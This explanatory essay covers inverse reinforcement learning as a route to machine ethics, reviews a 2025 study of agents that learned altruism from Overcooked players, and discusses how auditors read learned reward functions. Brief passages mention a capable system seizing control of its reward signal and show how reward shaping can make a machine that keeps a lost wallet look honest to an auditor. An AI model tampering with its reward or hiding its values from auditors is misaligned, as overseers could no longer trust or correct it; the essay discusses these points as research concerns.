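# Learning Ethics from Observed Human Behaviour: Readable Rewards, Inherited Bias and Transfer to New Domains

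## What does it mean to learn ethics by watching people?

Learning ethics from observed behaviour is one approach to machine ethics, the field that tries to make computer systems act in morally acceptable ways. Designers give the system records of what people did, rather than a list of duties, and the system infers what those people value. It usually represents these values as a function that gives a number to each situation or action, and it then acts to collect high numbers. The records may come from drivers on a motorway, players of an economic game, or people who pick the better of two chatbot answers.

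The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach skills to machines and to find out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is maximising. Researchers began discussing its use in ethics some fifteen years later. Both the hopes for this use and the objections to it depend on a small amount of mathematics.

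### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning and its inverse share one model of acting over time, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states: every situation that can arise, described in whatever detail the designer has chosen.
- A, the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: how likely state s′ is to follow if the agent takes action a in state s.
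- R(s, a, s′), the reward function: a number for each such step. Simpler versions attach the number to the state alone and write R(s).
- γ, the discount factor, usually a little below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

"Markov" means that transitions and rewards depend only on the present step. If the past matters, the designer has to include it in the state.

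A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking each action a in each state s. Its value is the discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, averaged over many runs of the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes R as given and searches for the policy with the highest value.

Somebody has to supply R, and that is harder than it sounds. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took motorway driving as their example. A driver wants to keep a safe distance, stay well away from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed and not change lanes too often, and a reward function must state exactly how much of one is worth how much of another. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently and still could not write those weights down with any confidence. (In English the reward is easy to state, they added. It is perhaps "personal happiness".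 The trouble is computing that from the positions of the cars.)

### Copying actions, or inferring a reward

The driver can provide demonstrations by driving. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person, the demonstrator, took in them. The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains the machine to take the same action as the demonstrator in the same situation, without using a reward function.

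The crudest method that Abbeel and Ng used for comparison shows the weakness of copying. It repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert, and picked an action at random in every other state. Better cloning methods interpolate between the states they have seen, but they still learn what the demonstrator did and don't represent the demonstrator's goal. Computer scientist Daniel Kasenberg gave another reason not to rely on copying actions in a blog post about the moral use of these methods, *AI Ethics* (2017). The learner may be unable to perform the actions, as when the demonstrator has legs and the robot has wheels.

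IRL infers R from the same recordings. In an invented example, a driver passes a school, and her reward is computed from two features, or measurable properties of the situation. She gains 1 point for each second at normal speed and loses c points for each second close to a pedestrian, where c is unknown. Driving cautiously gives her 15 seconds at normal speed and half a second close to a pedestrian. Driving fast gives her 20 seconds and 3 seconds respectively. Without discounting, the cautious trip is worth 15 − 0.5c points and the fast one 20 − 3c. If the learner sees her choose caution every time and assumes that she always takes the better option, it can conclude that 15 − 0.5c > 20 − 3c, so c > 2.

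The learner can't conclude any more than that, because a penalty of 3 explains her driving as well as a penalty of 300 does. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in every version of the problem they studied. It is now more often called underdetermination. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. But other differences do change it, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they may do so only in states that the demonstrator never visited.

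Abbeel and Ng found a method that works despite this problem. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w lists their weights. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum applied to the feature totals that the policy accumulates on average. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and searches again for weights under which the expert outscores every policy collected so far. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin larger than some small ε. A suitable mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same average feature totals as the expert, so it scores within ε of the expert under any weights of bounded size, including the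 true ones.

Abbeel and Ng said that their method may never recover the true weights. This hardly matters to someone who wants a car that drives well in familiar traffic, but it matters more to someone who hoped to learn what the driver values.

### People who do not always choose the best option

Real drivers are sometimes careless, and a learner that assumes perfect choice will break on the first careless trip, because no sensible reward explains it. The usual repair is an assumption called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Written out for an option a among several,

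P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β V(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

With only two options the formula can be turned round to read values off frequencies. Dividing P(A) by P(B) leaves exp(β(V(A) − V(B))), so

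V(A) − V(B) = (1/β) × ln(P(A)/P(B)).

If someone picks A over B 80% of the time and β = 1, the inferred value gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the driver at the school is cautious 80% of the time, then 2.5c − 5 = 1.39, so c is about 2.6. We can estimate c because the model allows for imperfect choices, whereas assuming perfect choice gave only a lower bound.

The number depends on β, though. If β = 0.5, which describes a sloppier driver, the same 80% implies a gap of 2.77 and a cost of about 3.1. The learner has to assume a value for β because the frequency alone cannot determine it.

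Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer described in 2022 as the most popular formulation, extends the idea from single choices to whole sequences. It models the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. It therefore treats the demonstrator's poor actions as random mistakes and gives every recorded action a probability above zero.

All of these methods assume that the observed person is pursuing a goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student under Stuart Russell at Berkeley, made this point in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). His interviewer suggested that IRL is an empirical way of doing descriptive ethics, that is, of establishing what values a given agent in fact has. Hadfield-Menell accepted that reading but preferred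 to think of IRL in terms of its bias. Every learning method has some bias that governs how it generalises to new cases, and the bias of IRL is to treat people's behaviour as directed at a goal. Although he advocated IRL, he thought that modelling people as optimal is "just not a fair assumption".

On either reading, the result is a description of what people pursue, and nothing in the mathematics addresses whether they ought to pursue it.

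### When the behaviour is a choice between answers

A designer can also watch more actively, by giving a person two options and recording which one they choose. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two attempts they preferred. Gleave and Toyer note that such comparisons can avoid the ambiguity that demonstrations leave, because the designer can ask about situations that no demonstrator entered. However, comparisons take more mental effort from the person answering.

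Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the same device on a large scale. Raters see two answers to one question and choose between them. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r, on the assumption that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, so if 80% of raters favour one answer, the scores of the pair should drift towards a gap of 1.39, just as before. The developers next train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A rater's choice is therefore observed behaviour in the full sense, and the reward model is the learned reward function. (Language models also go through a stage of behaviour cloning, and it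 comes first: they learn to continue text in the way that the people who wrote it did.)

Raters differ from drivers in two ways. A driver who slows down loses time, while a rater gives up nothing by preferring the generous answer to the selfish one. Also, a driver's 80% describes one person. Among raters, 80% may come from a hundred people who each wavered or from eighty who firmly disagreed with the other twenty, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

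### Why anyone proposed this for ethics

The proposal that drew the most criticism appears in a short passage of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), an article first published in 2015 to accompany an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Russell and his co-authors argued that spelling out human preferences explicitly may not be practical for future systems that act on their own across many domains. Their example was a utility function that encompasses an entire body of law. They argued that even a literal rendering of the law was far beyond anyone's ability, and that it would work badly if someone managed it, because legislators expect people to apply the text flexibly, case by case, using background values that a machine may lack.

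They also thought that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate a reward signal given by hand, or take control of it. So they wanted methods that would let a system acquire values while running, and tentatively suggested that IRL "may offer a viable approach". Other candidates included methods that assume a different psychology in the person observed and methods modelled on how humans acquire their ethics.

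The other attraction came from engineering. Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ...". The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory essay, quotes nearly the same words from Ng and Russell. In the case of the driver at the school, a list of her actions covers one street on certain mornings. The penalty she puts on passing close to a pedestrian is a single number, and it may also apply on a street she has never seen. This appealed for ethics because a compact statement of what people care about could be learned once and then used in other places. But Abbeel and Ng assumed that rewards transfer, as the natural starting point for their method, and their guarantee covers performance only in the decision process where the expert was observed.

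### The critique of 2017

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz replied directly to Russell and his co-authors. They reported the case for IRL, that explicit rules "seem too rigid" to apply across many domains, and agreed that nobody could hard-code the whole of morality. They disagreed with Russell's group about what a machine can learn from observation. People judge an action by the intention and reasons behind it, the norms in play and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot in a queue might learn to match the words "standing in line" to the right behaviour. But someone nearby may want to be told that it is waiting for a ticket, or how a queue works, and the robot can't get either explanation from an inferred preference.

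The paper raised three difficulties that the proposal still faces, one of which is readability. Arnold and colleagues called the training "opaque" because people would find it hard to retrace what the system had learned from which examples, and the system would contain no explicit values or rules that someone could inspect and change. Kasenberg writes more bluntly in a blog post that IRL produces a relationship between some numbers and some other numbers.

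Another problem is that a system will inherit any unethical behaviour it learns from. In one example, a learner watches a shoplifter and takes up shoplifting.

The remaining difficulty is transfer. The learner cannot choose which situations it observes, so it may never learn what is right in situations it has not seen. Kasenberg added that a reward function is tied to the states of the setting in which it was learned, and may not translate clearly to a setting described by different facts.

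Critics have not always listed the problems this way. Arnold and colleagues include biased data, generalisation and norms that depend on earlier events among the technical challenges, and argue separately that opacity is a failure of accountability. Kasenberg's post covers history-dependent norms, context and interpretability, but mentions only in passing that people do not always do what is right. He also doubted that even enthusiasts would want IRL to be a machine's only source of morals.

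The paper relied on argument and toy examples: a shop with one trinket, a decision process with three states, and a grid of nine squares. Arnold and colleagues used the grid to illustrate their alternative, a hybrid in which explicit norms constrain a learner that otherwise pursues reward. They ran no experiment on human behaviour, so the paper could show that each difficulty was possible but offered little evidence of its size.

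## What happened when a machine learned altruism from 300 game players?

Eight years after the critique, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) provided evidence from human players. It used IRL to estimate how much the players of a cooking game cared about helping a stranger. The experiment, led from the University of Washington, is small, but it bears on all three objections. The researchers claim that a person can read what their agents learned, that the agents took on the habits of the people they observed, and that these habits carried over to a task that did not involve a kitchen.

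The idea came from child development. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, had studied altruism in children as young as 19 months and found that it varied with their cultural background. Children's values are more "caught" than "taught", he said in a news release from the University of Washington (2025). The team wanted a machine to pick up values the same way. In an earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), they called a universal moral code for AI "difficult or even impossible" to construct, because societies define morality differently. They proposed that a system should learn the code of the community it works in.

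### The game

The players played a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Two chefs work in separate halves of the room. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it and delivers it, which earns that chef 10 points. A round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. A counter between the two halves, called the "cooperation bridge", lets the left-hand chef leave an onion for the other. Doing so takes time, so the left-hand chef scores fewer points.

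Everyone played on the left in round 1. The players did not know that the chef on the right was a bot. The bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

The 300 players were adults living in the United States, of whom 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. In round 1, White players shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino players shared 0.24. This gap is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the groups overlap a great deal. The standard deviations, 0.21 and 0.28, are larger than the averages. The gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and a player's group accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing.

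In round 2 the players moved to the harder side. Half of them, chosen at random, played with a bot that left onions on the bridge, and the rest played with one that never did. Everyone returned to the left side for round 3. Oliveira and colleagues report that sharing doubled among the people who had received help and did not change significantly among the others. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in round 1.

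One minute of being helped changed how much people shared by about the same factor that separated the two groups. This makes it harder to treat the round 1 figures as settled cultural values. The machine learned only from round 1, before anyone had experienced the worse side of the kitchen.

### From onions to a reward function

The team cut the recordings into short demonstrations called traces. A trace starts when the player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it down, either on the bridge or in the player's own pot. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 (16%) ended on the bridge. The team then trained four agents. One learned from the White players' traces and another from the Latino players' traces. To mark the extremes, a third learned only from selfish traces, which ended in the player's own pot, and a fourth learned only from altruistic traces, which ended on the bridge.

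The researchers represented each moment of the game as 18 numbers. Six gave the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Four gave the direction it was facing, and four more marked its progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand. The last four recorded whether there was an onion on the bridge, whether there were onions in the pot, whether the agent had an onion and whether the other agent had one. The researchers picked these features by hand and fine-tuned them "based on heuristics and training results". The machine could therefore represent altruism only in terms of features they had chosen, and its task was to learn how much weight to give them.

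The reward function was a small neural network that took in the 18 numbers, passed them through a hidden layer of 200 units and gave out one number, the reward. It has about 4,000 adjustable weights. The training method was the maximum-entropy approach described earlier, with this network in place of a weighted sum of features. It ran in a loop:

1. Start with random weights, and so with an arbitrary reward function.
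2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that collects a lot of that reward.
3. Compare how often the policy visits each state, E[μ(s)], with how often the people visited it, μ_D(s).
4. Adjust the weights in the direction of μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)], which raises the reward in states that the people visited more often than the policy and lowers it where the policy went too often. Then return to step 2.

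When the two sets of visits match, the loop makes no further corrections, and the agent moves around the kitchen much as the group did.

### What the agents learned

To measure the result, the team used a sharing ratio. They took the average reward that a learned function assigns along sharing traces, with rewards rescaled to a common range, and divided it by the average along cooking traces. The agent trained on altruistic traces had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the selfish one. (Even the selfish agent scores above 0, because sharing and cooking both involve walking around with an onion, which it finds rewarding.)

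The ratio compares rewards, not the number of onions given away. According to the University of Washington, the Latino-trained agent also gave away more onions when it played, but the paper gives only single example runs of play and includes no such count.

This ordering is a modest achievement. As Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, supervised learning that mimicked each group would also produce an agent with that group's average behaviour. Their case for IRL is that people can also inspect the reward function and that it works in new settings.

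Three features stood out in the learned reward functions. Both the White-trained and the Latino-trained functions put a high value on onions in the pot, as expected, since the players were making soup. The Latino-trained function put a higher value on an onion lying on the bridge and on the other agent holding an onion. The researchers present this as an answer to the complaint about black boxes, since an administrator could check such values from time to time while a system goes on learning. This is more than the critics of 2017 thought IRL would offer. But a network with a hidden layer has no single weight for each feature, so these values only summarise what the network does and can mislead.

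As the critics predicted, the agent that saw only selfish traces also learned to be selfish, much like the shoplifting learner in the 2017 paper. The method doesn't establish whether 0.24 onions per soup is better than 0.14, or how many onions an agent ought to share.

### Six new kitchens

For the first test of transfer, the team made six new kitchens by moving the onion store, the counters and the agent's starting position. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in three of them and more steps in two, and the effort was about equal in one. The agents kept their old reward functions and had no further training on human data. The Latino-trained agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White-trained one in every kitchen. Both ratios were relatively high in the original kitchen and in the three where sharing took fewer steps.

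This is an advantage over the crudest kind of copying, which offers no basis for choosing an action when the stove moves. Still, each kitchen had the same onions, pots and bridge, so all 18 inputs kept their meanings. It would be harder to apply learned ethics to a situation described by different facts.

### Keep or Donate

The team built a second test for that case, called "Keep or Donate". An agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbour starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, they each pay an expense of 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2), and the agent either keeps its balance or donates 1 unit. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the neighbour receives 2. The agent earns about 1.25 units per step on average and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare. The neighbour earns 0.25 and also spends 1.2, so it quickly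 goes broke without help.

The kitchen reward function cannot score the new task, because the task has no onions. The researchers replaced its features by hand, changing "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource", and kept the values from the kitchen. The value of "I have the resource" was 1 in every case. The value of "other agent has the resource" was 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained one. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent's own balance fell to zero. They then trained each agent on the new task with ordinary reinforcement learning.

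The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. Both agents tended to give when their own balance was high and the other player's had run out. The result held when the team doubled the game's length and when they changed the odds of a large expense.

A one-step simplification, which is not in the paper, helps explain the result. Suppose a gift now would keep the neighbour from hitting zero but add a probability p that the agent hits zero. The gift is worth w, the value of the neighbour having money. If the agent hits zero, it loses the 1 point it had for holding money and incurs the penalty of 1, so it loses 2 points in total. The expected loss is therefore 2p, and the agent should give when p < w/2.

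| Agent | Value of the other's holding (w) | Value of its own holding | Gives if the added risk of ruin is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | never gives |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Altruistic | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The full task is more complicated, since the agent looks ahead and a gift can matter for several steps. But the agents differ only in w, so the one with 0.27 should donate more than the one with 0.08. Running the game for longer or changing the expenses tests whether this arithmetic is stable, but not whether people who share onions also give money.

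The thresholds also depend on choices that no player made. If the penalty for running out were 3 instead of 1, ruin would mean losing 4 points and the thresholds would fall to 2% and 6.75%. The mapping could also have been different, since "Agent has onion" was among the features and looks like a closer match for "I have the resource" than onions already cooking.

The value of 0.27 is also hard to interpret. As the researchers describe it, a trace stops when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. Within a trace, "other agent has onion" can therefore only register an onion that the other chef was already carrying, from its own store or from an earlier gift. Earlier gifts may explain the higher value for Latino players, but it is hard to be confident that the number measures how much they cared about the other chef having onions.

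Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the link by hand, that the transfer works "under certain assumptions" and that hand-crafted features can introduce bias. They also note that nobody has tested whether Latino and White people differ in the donation game as the agents do. If they don't, the agents would be culturally misaligned by the team's own standard. The team cites a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard economic trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A person's generosity in one setting may be a poor guide to their generosity in another.

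### Who the players were

The two groups also differed in sex, with women making up 78% of the White sample and 52% of the Latino sample. The team report in an appendix that men shared about 10% more than women in round 1, an effect they describe as double the size of the cultural one. If "10%" means 0.10 onions per soup, the different mix of men and women would by itself produce a gap of about 0.026 onions, about a quarter of the observed 0.10.

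The researchers confirmed in the human data that Latino players still shared significantly more as a group. But they sorted the training traces by ethnicity and describe no correction for sex, so the "White" reward function partly reflects a sample with more women in it. Based on their figures, two agents trained one on men and the other on women would probably have differed more than the pair they built.

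Political differences between the samples are less of a concern for the learned rewards. The Latino sample had more people on the left (55% against 43%), more on the right and fewer in the centre. The appendix links politics to behaviour only in round 3, where left-leaning players who had received help shared more than centrists who had also received it. But the team say they would need 205 people in each political group to rule out a missed effect.

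Another limitation is that players had no money at stake. They received a flat fee, $2 on the main recruitment platform for about ten minutes, regardless of how many soups they delivered, so sharing lowered only their score. The researchers think this may have accentuated the difference between the groups, and that the difference could change if each onion cost real money.

Altruism may also be the wrong name for what the players showed. The left-hand chef had an unearned advantage, so some players might have shared out of fairness, and the team suggests that the reward functions may have captured some of this. Others may just have responded to the call for help. The team recorded behaviour and did not ask players about their beliefs or intentions.

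Finally, each group received one reward function, whether its average came from many people who shared occasionally or from a few who shared a lot. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) reports the researchers' view that culturally attuned AI should recognise context, not categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. That would be difficult for a system that chose a reward function by the user's ethnicity, because ethnicity accounted for about 4% of the variation among the players it learned from.

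### Learned prejudice, and the proposed filters

Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system that adapts to its surroundings may also learn "stereotypes, prejudice, and discrimination" if these are common around it. They compare it to children, who acquire racial biases by watching adults, and to earlier AI systems trained on biased data. They also worry that someone could use such a system to imitate a person's cultural identity and win that person's trust.

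They reply that their approach allows designers to add filters. One filter would monitor what the system observes while it learns, and another would monitor what it does afterwards, to stop conduct that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the society's principles. The team built neither. Someone would have to define discrimination for the filters, since a system that has learned a prejudice has no basis for flagging it, and it is still an open question whether such filters can work.

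### Since publication

Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that he expects the method to scale with more data and more variety, and that a company could tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. He and his co-authors are more cautious in the paper, where they don't know how much data or which new features a new culture would require. They would like future systems to learn their own features, but acknowledge that these may be hard to interpret. Both advantages they claim for IRL currently depend on features they chose themselves, so the method could lose its readability as it scales up.

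No replication with new players seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor any detailed published criticism. Related work has used simulated demonstrators. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring how agents weigh values named in advance, and tests it on simulated firefighting and route choice.

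The most relevant test also takes place in an Overcooked kitchen. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model each player's reward as what the player wants for itself plus λ, the player's altruism, times the average of what the others want for themselves. They proved that an observer can determine λ exactly from behaviour if the observer sees each player in two sufficiently different groups and the players respond to one another as the model assumes. With only one group, the players' own wants remain ambiguous even when the observer already knows λ.

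Villin and Dimitrakakis then simulated three mildly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs, inferred the chefs' rewards, and used those rewards to build AI partners with any desired level of altruism. When their method saw all three pairs, the partners were about as helpful as ones that knew the true rewards. An existing method that saw one pair did much worse. As they raised the intended altruism of that method's partners, the chefs in the human role were no better off and sometimes worse off.

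The Washington players all met the same bot in the same kitchen in round 1, so their data lack the variety that Villin and Dimitrakakis found useful. The comparison is loose, because the Washington agents have no λ and instead value onions in particular places. This raises a similar doubt about whether they are altruistic, since an agent that values an onion on the bridge gets its reward whether or not the other chef picks it up.

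## Can a person read a learned reward function?

The Washington team suggested that an administrator could check the values a system has learned. The administrator may want to know what earns reward, what the system will do, or why it has a particular reward. Explaining why it has that reward means finding out whether the people it watched cared about what is being rewarded or the value assigned to it arose in some other way. A list of rewards shows what earns reward, but it can mislead a reader about the system's behaviour even when every number is correct.

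### The returned wallet

The numbers in a reward function can change a great deal without any change in the best policy. The best-known way of changing them is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In an invented example, a machine holding a lost wallet earns 1 for returning it and 0 for keeping it. Let Φ be 2 in the state of holding the wallet and 0 in every other state. Both acts end the holding state, so both lose 2 points. Returning the wallet then earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and keeping it earns 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. Someone who looked up the reward for returning the wallet would find a penalty and might conclude that the machine had learned to avoid returning it. But the machine still returns the wallet, because −1 is better than −2.

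The missing points are now earned one step earlier. Picking up the wallet used to earn 0 and now earns γ × 2, or 1.8 if γ = 0.9. Picking it up and returning it is therefore worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9, and picking it up and keeping it is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0. Both totals are the same as before the change.

This works for any potential, because the added terms cancel. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

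γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on for later steps. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, as long as the potential is 0 where the episode ends. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that this holds for any transition probabilities, so two rewards that differ only by shaping remain equivalent in a new environment.

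Shaping can also make a dishonest machine look honest. Suppose keeping the wallet earns 1, returning it earns 0, and Φ is −2 while the machine holds it. Shaping raises the reward for returning the wallet to 2, which looks like approval, but it also raises the reward for keeping it to 3, so the machine still keeps the wallet.

This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive an auditor. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for learning rewards, including adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method learns a function that matches each action's advantage, meaning how far the action falls short of the best one available. If outcomes are certain, this function is the original reward shaped with Φ set to the value of the best policy. Every best action then scores 0, and all other actions score below 0.

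| Step | Original reward | Φ = 2 while holding the wallet | Φ = value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the wallet | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Return it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Keep it | 0 | −2 | −1 |

All three columns lead to the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave note that human feedback may contain shaping too, since people tend to reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it. Booth's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), found that experts who write rewards by hand do so with a particular learning algorithm in mind, so even these rewards don't purely express what the experts want.

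### Probing a reward with altered images

If the reward function is a neural network, a reader first has to find out which inputs affect it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image where a small change would most alter the output. They then altered images by hand and fed them to the network to test what the maps suggested.

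Their simplest environment was an 11 × 11 grid in which an agent walks to a goal block, placed at random in one of two corners. The agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the reward network directly on the correct rewards, which should be much easier than inferring them from human behaviour. The network takes in two images, one from before each move and one from after it. It needs the earlier image to apply the true rule, because that image shows where the goal is. But the saliency map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the later image.

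Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a different rule, giving 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in training because the agent hides the goal block by standing on it. The altered images supported this guess. When the goal was deleted from the grid, the network gave a reward close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When a second goal was added, it gave about 0 when the agent reached one of them, and with many goals it gave a large negative number.

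The method showed what earned reward and exposed a mistake, but it didn't predict how agents would behave. In a grid with two goals, where the network's outputs were badly wrong, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They did so because reaching a goal still earned slightly more than not reaching one. In other environments the mistake would be disastrous. The researchers imagined a grid with an object that deletes all the goals, and an agent trained on this reward would seek that object out.

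They found the same gap in two Atari games, where reward means scoring a point. In Seaquest the network relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout it relied on the ball, because the displayed score changes one step too late to help. The team then removed the display from both games. The Breakout network's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier. An auditor would expect the Seaquest agent to suffer more. But agents trained on the Seaquest network earned 41% as much as agents trained on the true reward when the display was present, and 58% when it was absent. For Breakout the figures were 39% and 35%. (These percentages come from a table of single returns without error bars, so the small differences may mean nothing.)

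Michaud and colleagues concluded that tools for interpreting learned reward functions treat every change in output as equally important, even though swapping the two best options changes behaviour a lot and multiplying all rewards by a thousand doesn't change it at all. They also warned that these tools could give engineers a false sense of security, because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to.

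### Simplifying the reward before showing it

Jenner and Gleave tried to use shaping to make reward functions easier to read. When many reward functions lead to the same best policy, their program searches for the most readable one and displays it. The program adjusts Φ to minimise a quantity such as the average absolute size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Minimising a different quantity favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

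In the wallet example, if Φ = 2 while holding the wallet, the absolute rewards for picking it up, returning it and keeping it add up to 1.8 + 1 + 2 = 4.8. If Φ = 0, they add up to 1, the lowest total possible when the potentials of all other states stay at 0. The program would therefore recover the original reward, whose only nonzero value is the 1 for returning the wallet.

The method did nearly as well on rewards that the researchers had disguised on purpose. They took a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and added various kinds of shaping, including random potentials that made the picture of the reward unreadable. Each time, the method recovered a reward close to the original single rewarded square.

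The program did much worse on rewards that a machine had learned. Rewards learned from simulated choices between pairs of paths still looked very noisy after simplification, though the goal was often somewhat easier to see. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations, by the adversarial method above, were further from the truth, and shaping couldn't close the gap. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the program simplified the learned rewards considerably but left some noise. The researchers think this noise probably reflects real errors in what the machine learned. If so, a display that stays noisy can warn an auditor about those errors, but it doesn't show what the machine values.

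Another drawback of simplification is that the guarantee covers only the best policy, which a real training process may not find. Shaping can make the search easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version that the auditor approved.

### Distances, trees and test questions

Another approach is to compute how far a learned reward is from the right one. EPIC, a measure Gleave and others introduced in 2020, removes the effects of shaping and scale from both functions and then checks how closely the remaining numbers correlate. The three columns for the wallet would be at distance zero from one another. Later measures refine the comparison, for example by leaving out physically impossible steps, but all such measures need a second reward function. In a benchmark, the designer can supply the true reward, but Michaud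 and colleagues observe that people turn to reward learning because they can't write the true reward down. Without it, an auditor could still use EPIC to see whether several learned rewards resemble one another, but they might all be wrong in the same way.

A decision tree reads more like sentences, such as "if the agent is holding a wallet and hands it to its owner, the reward is 1". Russell and Santos fitted trees to existing reward functions in 2019 and used them to rank the features by importance. Michaud and colleagues object that such a tree is only a simplified model of the reward and may leave out the dangerous parts. A designer can avoid this objection by making the tree itself the reward that the machine maximises. The reader then sees the reward the machine actually uses, but the tree is still only as good as the features at its branches, and a shaped reward can be written as a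 tree just as clearly as an unshaped one.

An auditor can also ask the machine to choose between options instead of reading its reward numbers. Brown and colleagues proposed this kind of test in 2021, with as few questions as possible. In the example of the driver at the school, her cautious trip was worth 15 − 0.5c and her fast one 20 − 3c, where c is the penalty for each second close to a pedestrian. A machine that picks the cautious trip must have a c above 2. The auditor can then offer it a fast trip with 20 seconds at normal speed and only 1 second near a pedestrian. This trip is worth 20 − c, which beats the cautious one unless c is above 10. Two answers are enough to place c below 2, between 2 and 10, or above 10.

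Reward shaping doesn't affect the result of such a test if the options are complete trips with the same start, because it changes all their values by the same amount. The test therefore comes closer to predicting behaviour than a display of rewards does. But a few questions are enough only if the reward has a known form, such as a weighted sum of two features. If the reward is an arbitrary neural network, good answers about school streets don't rule out a strange reward for something the auditor never asked about.

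### Do people understand the explanations?

All of these tools assume that a person can understand the result. Sanneman and Shah tested this at MIT in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They compared many ways of explaining a reward function and found that people understood less and worked harder as the number of features grew. Showing the reward directly was effective for both simple and complicated rewards, but giving people all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. Abstractions, which group related features, helped people understand more than any other method except showing the reward directly, and they reduced the workload when the reward was complicated.

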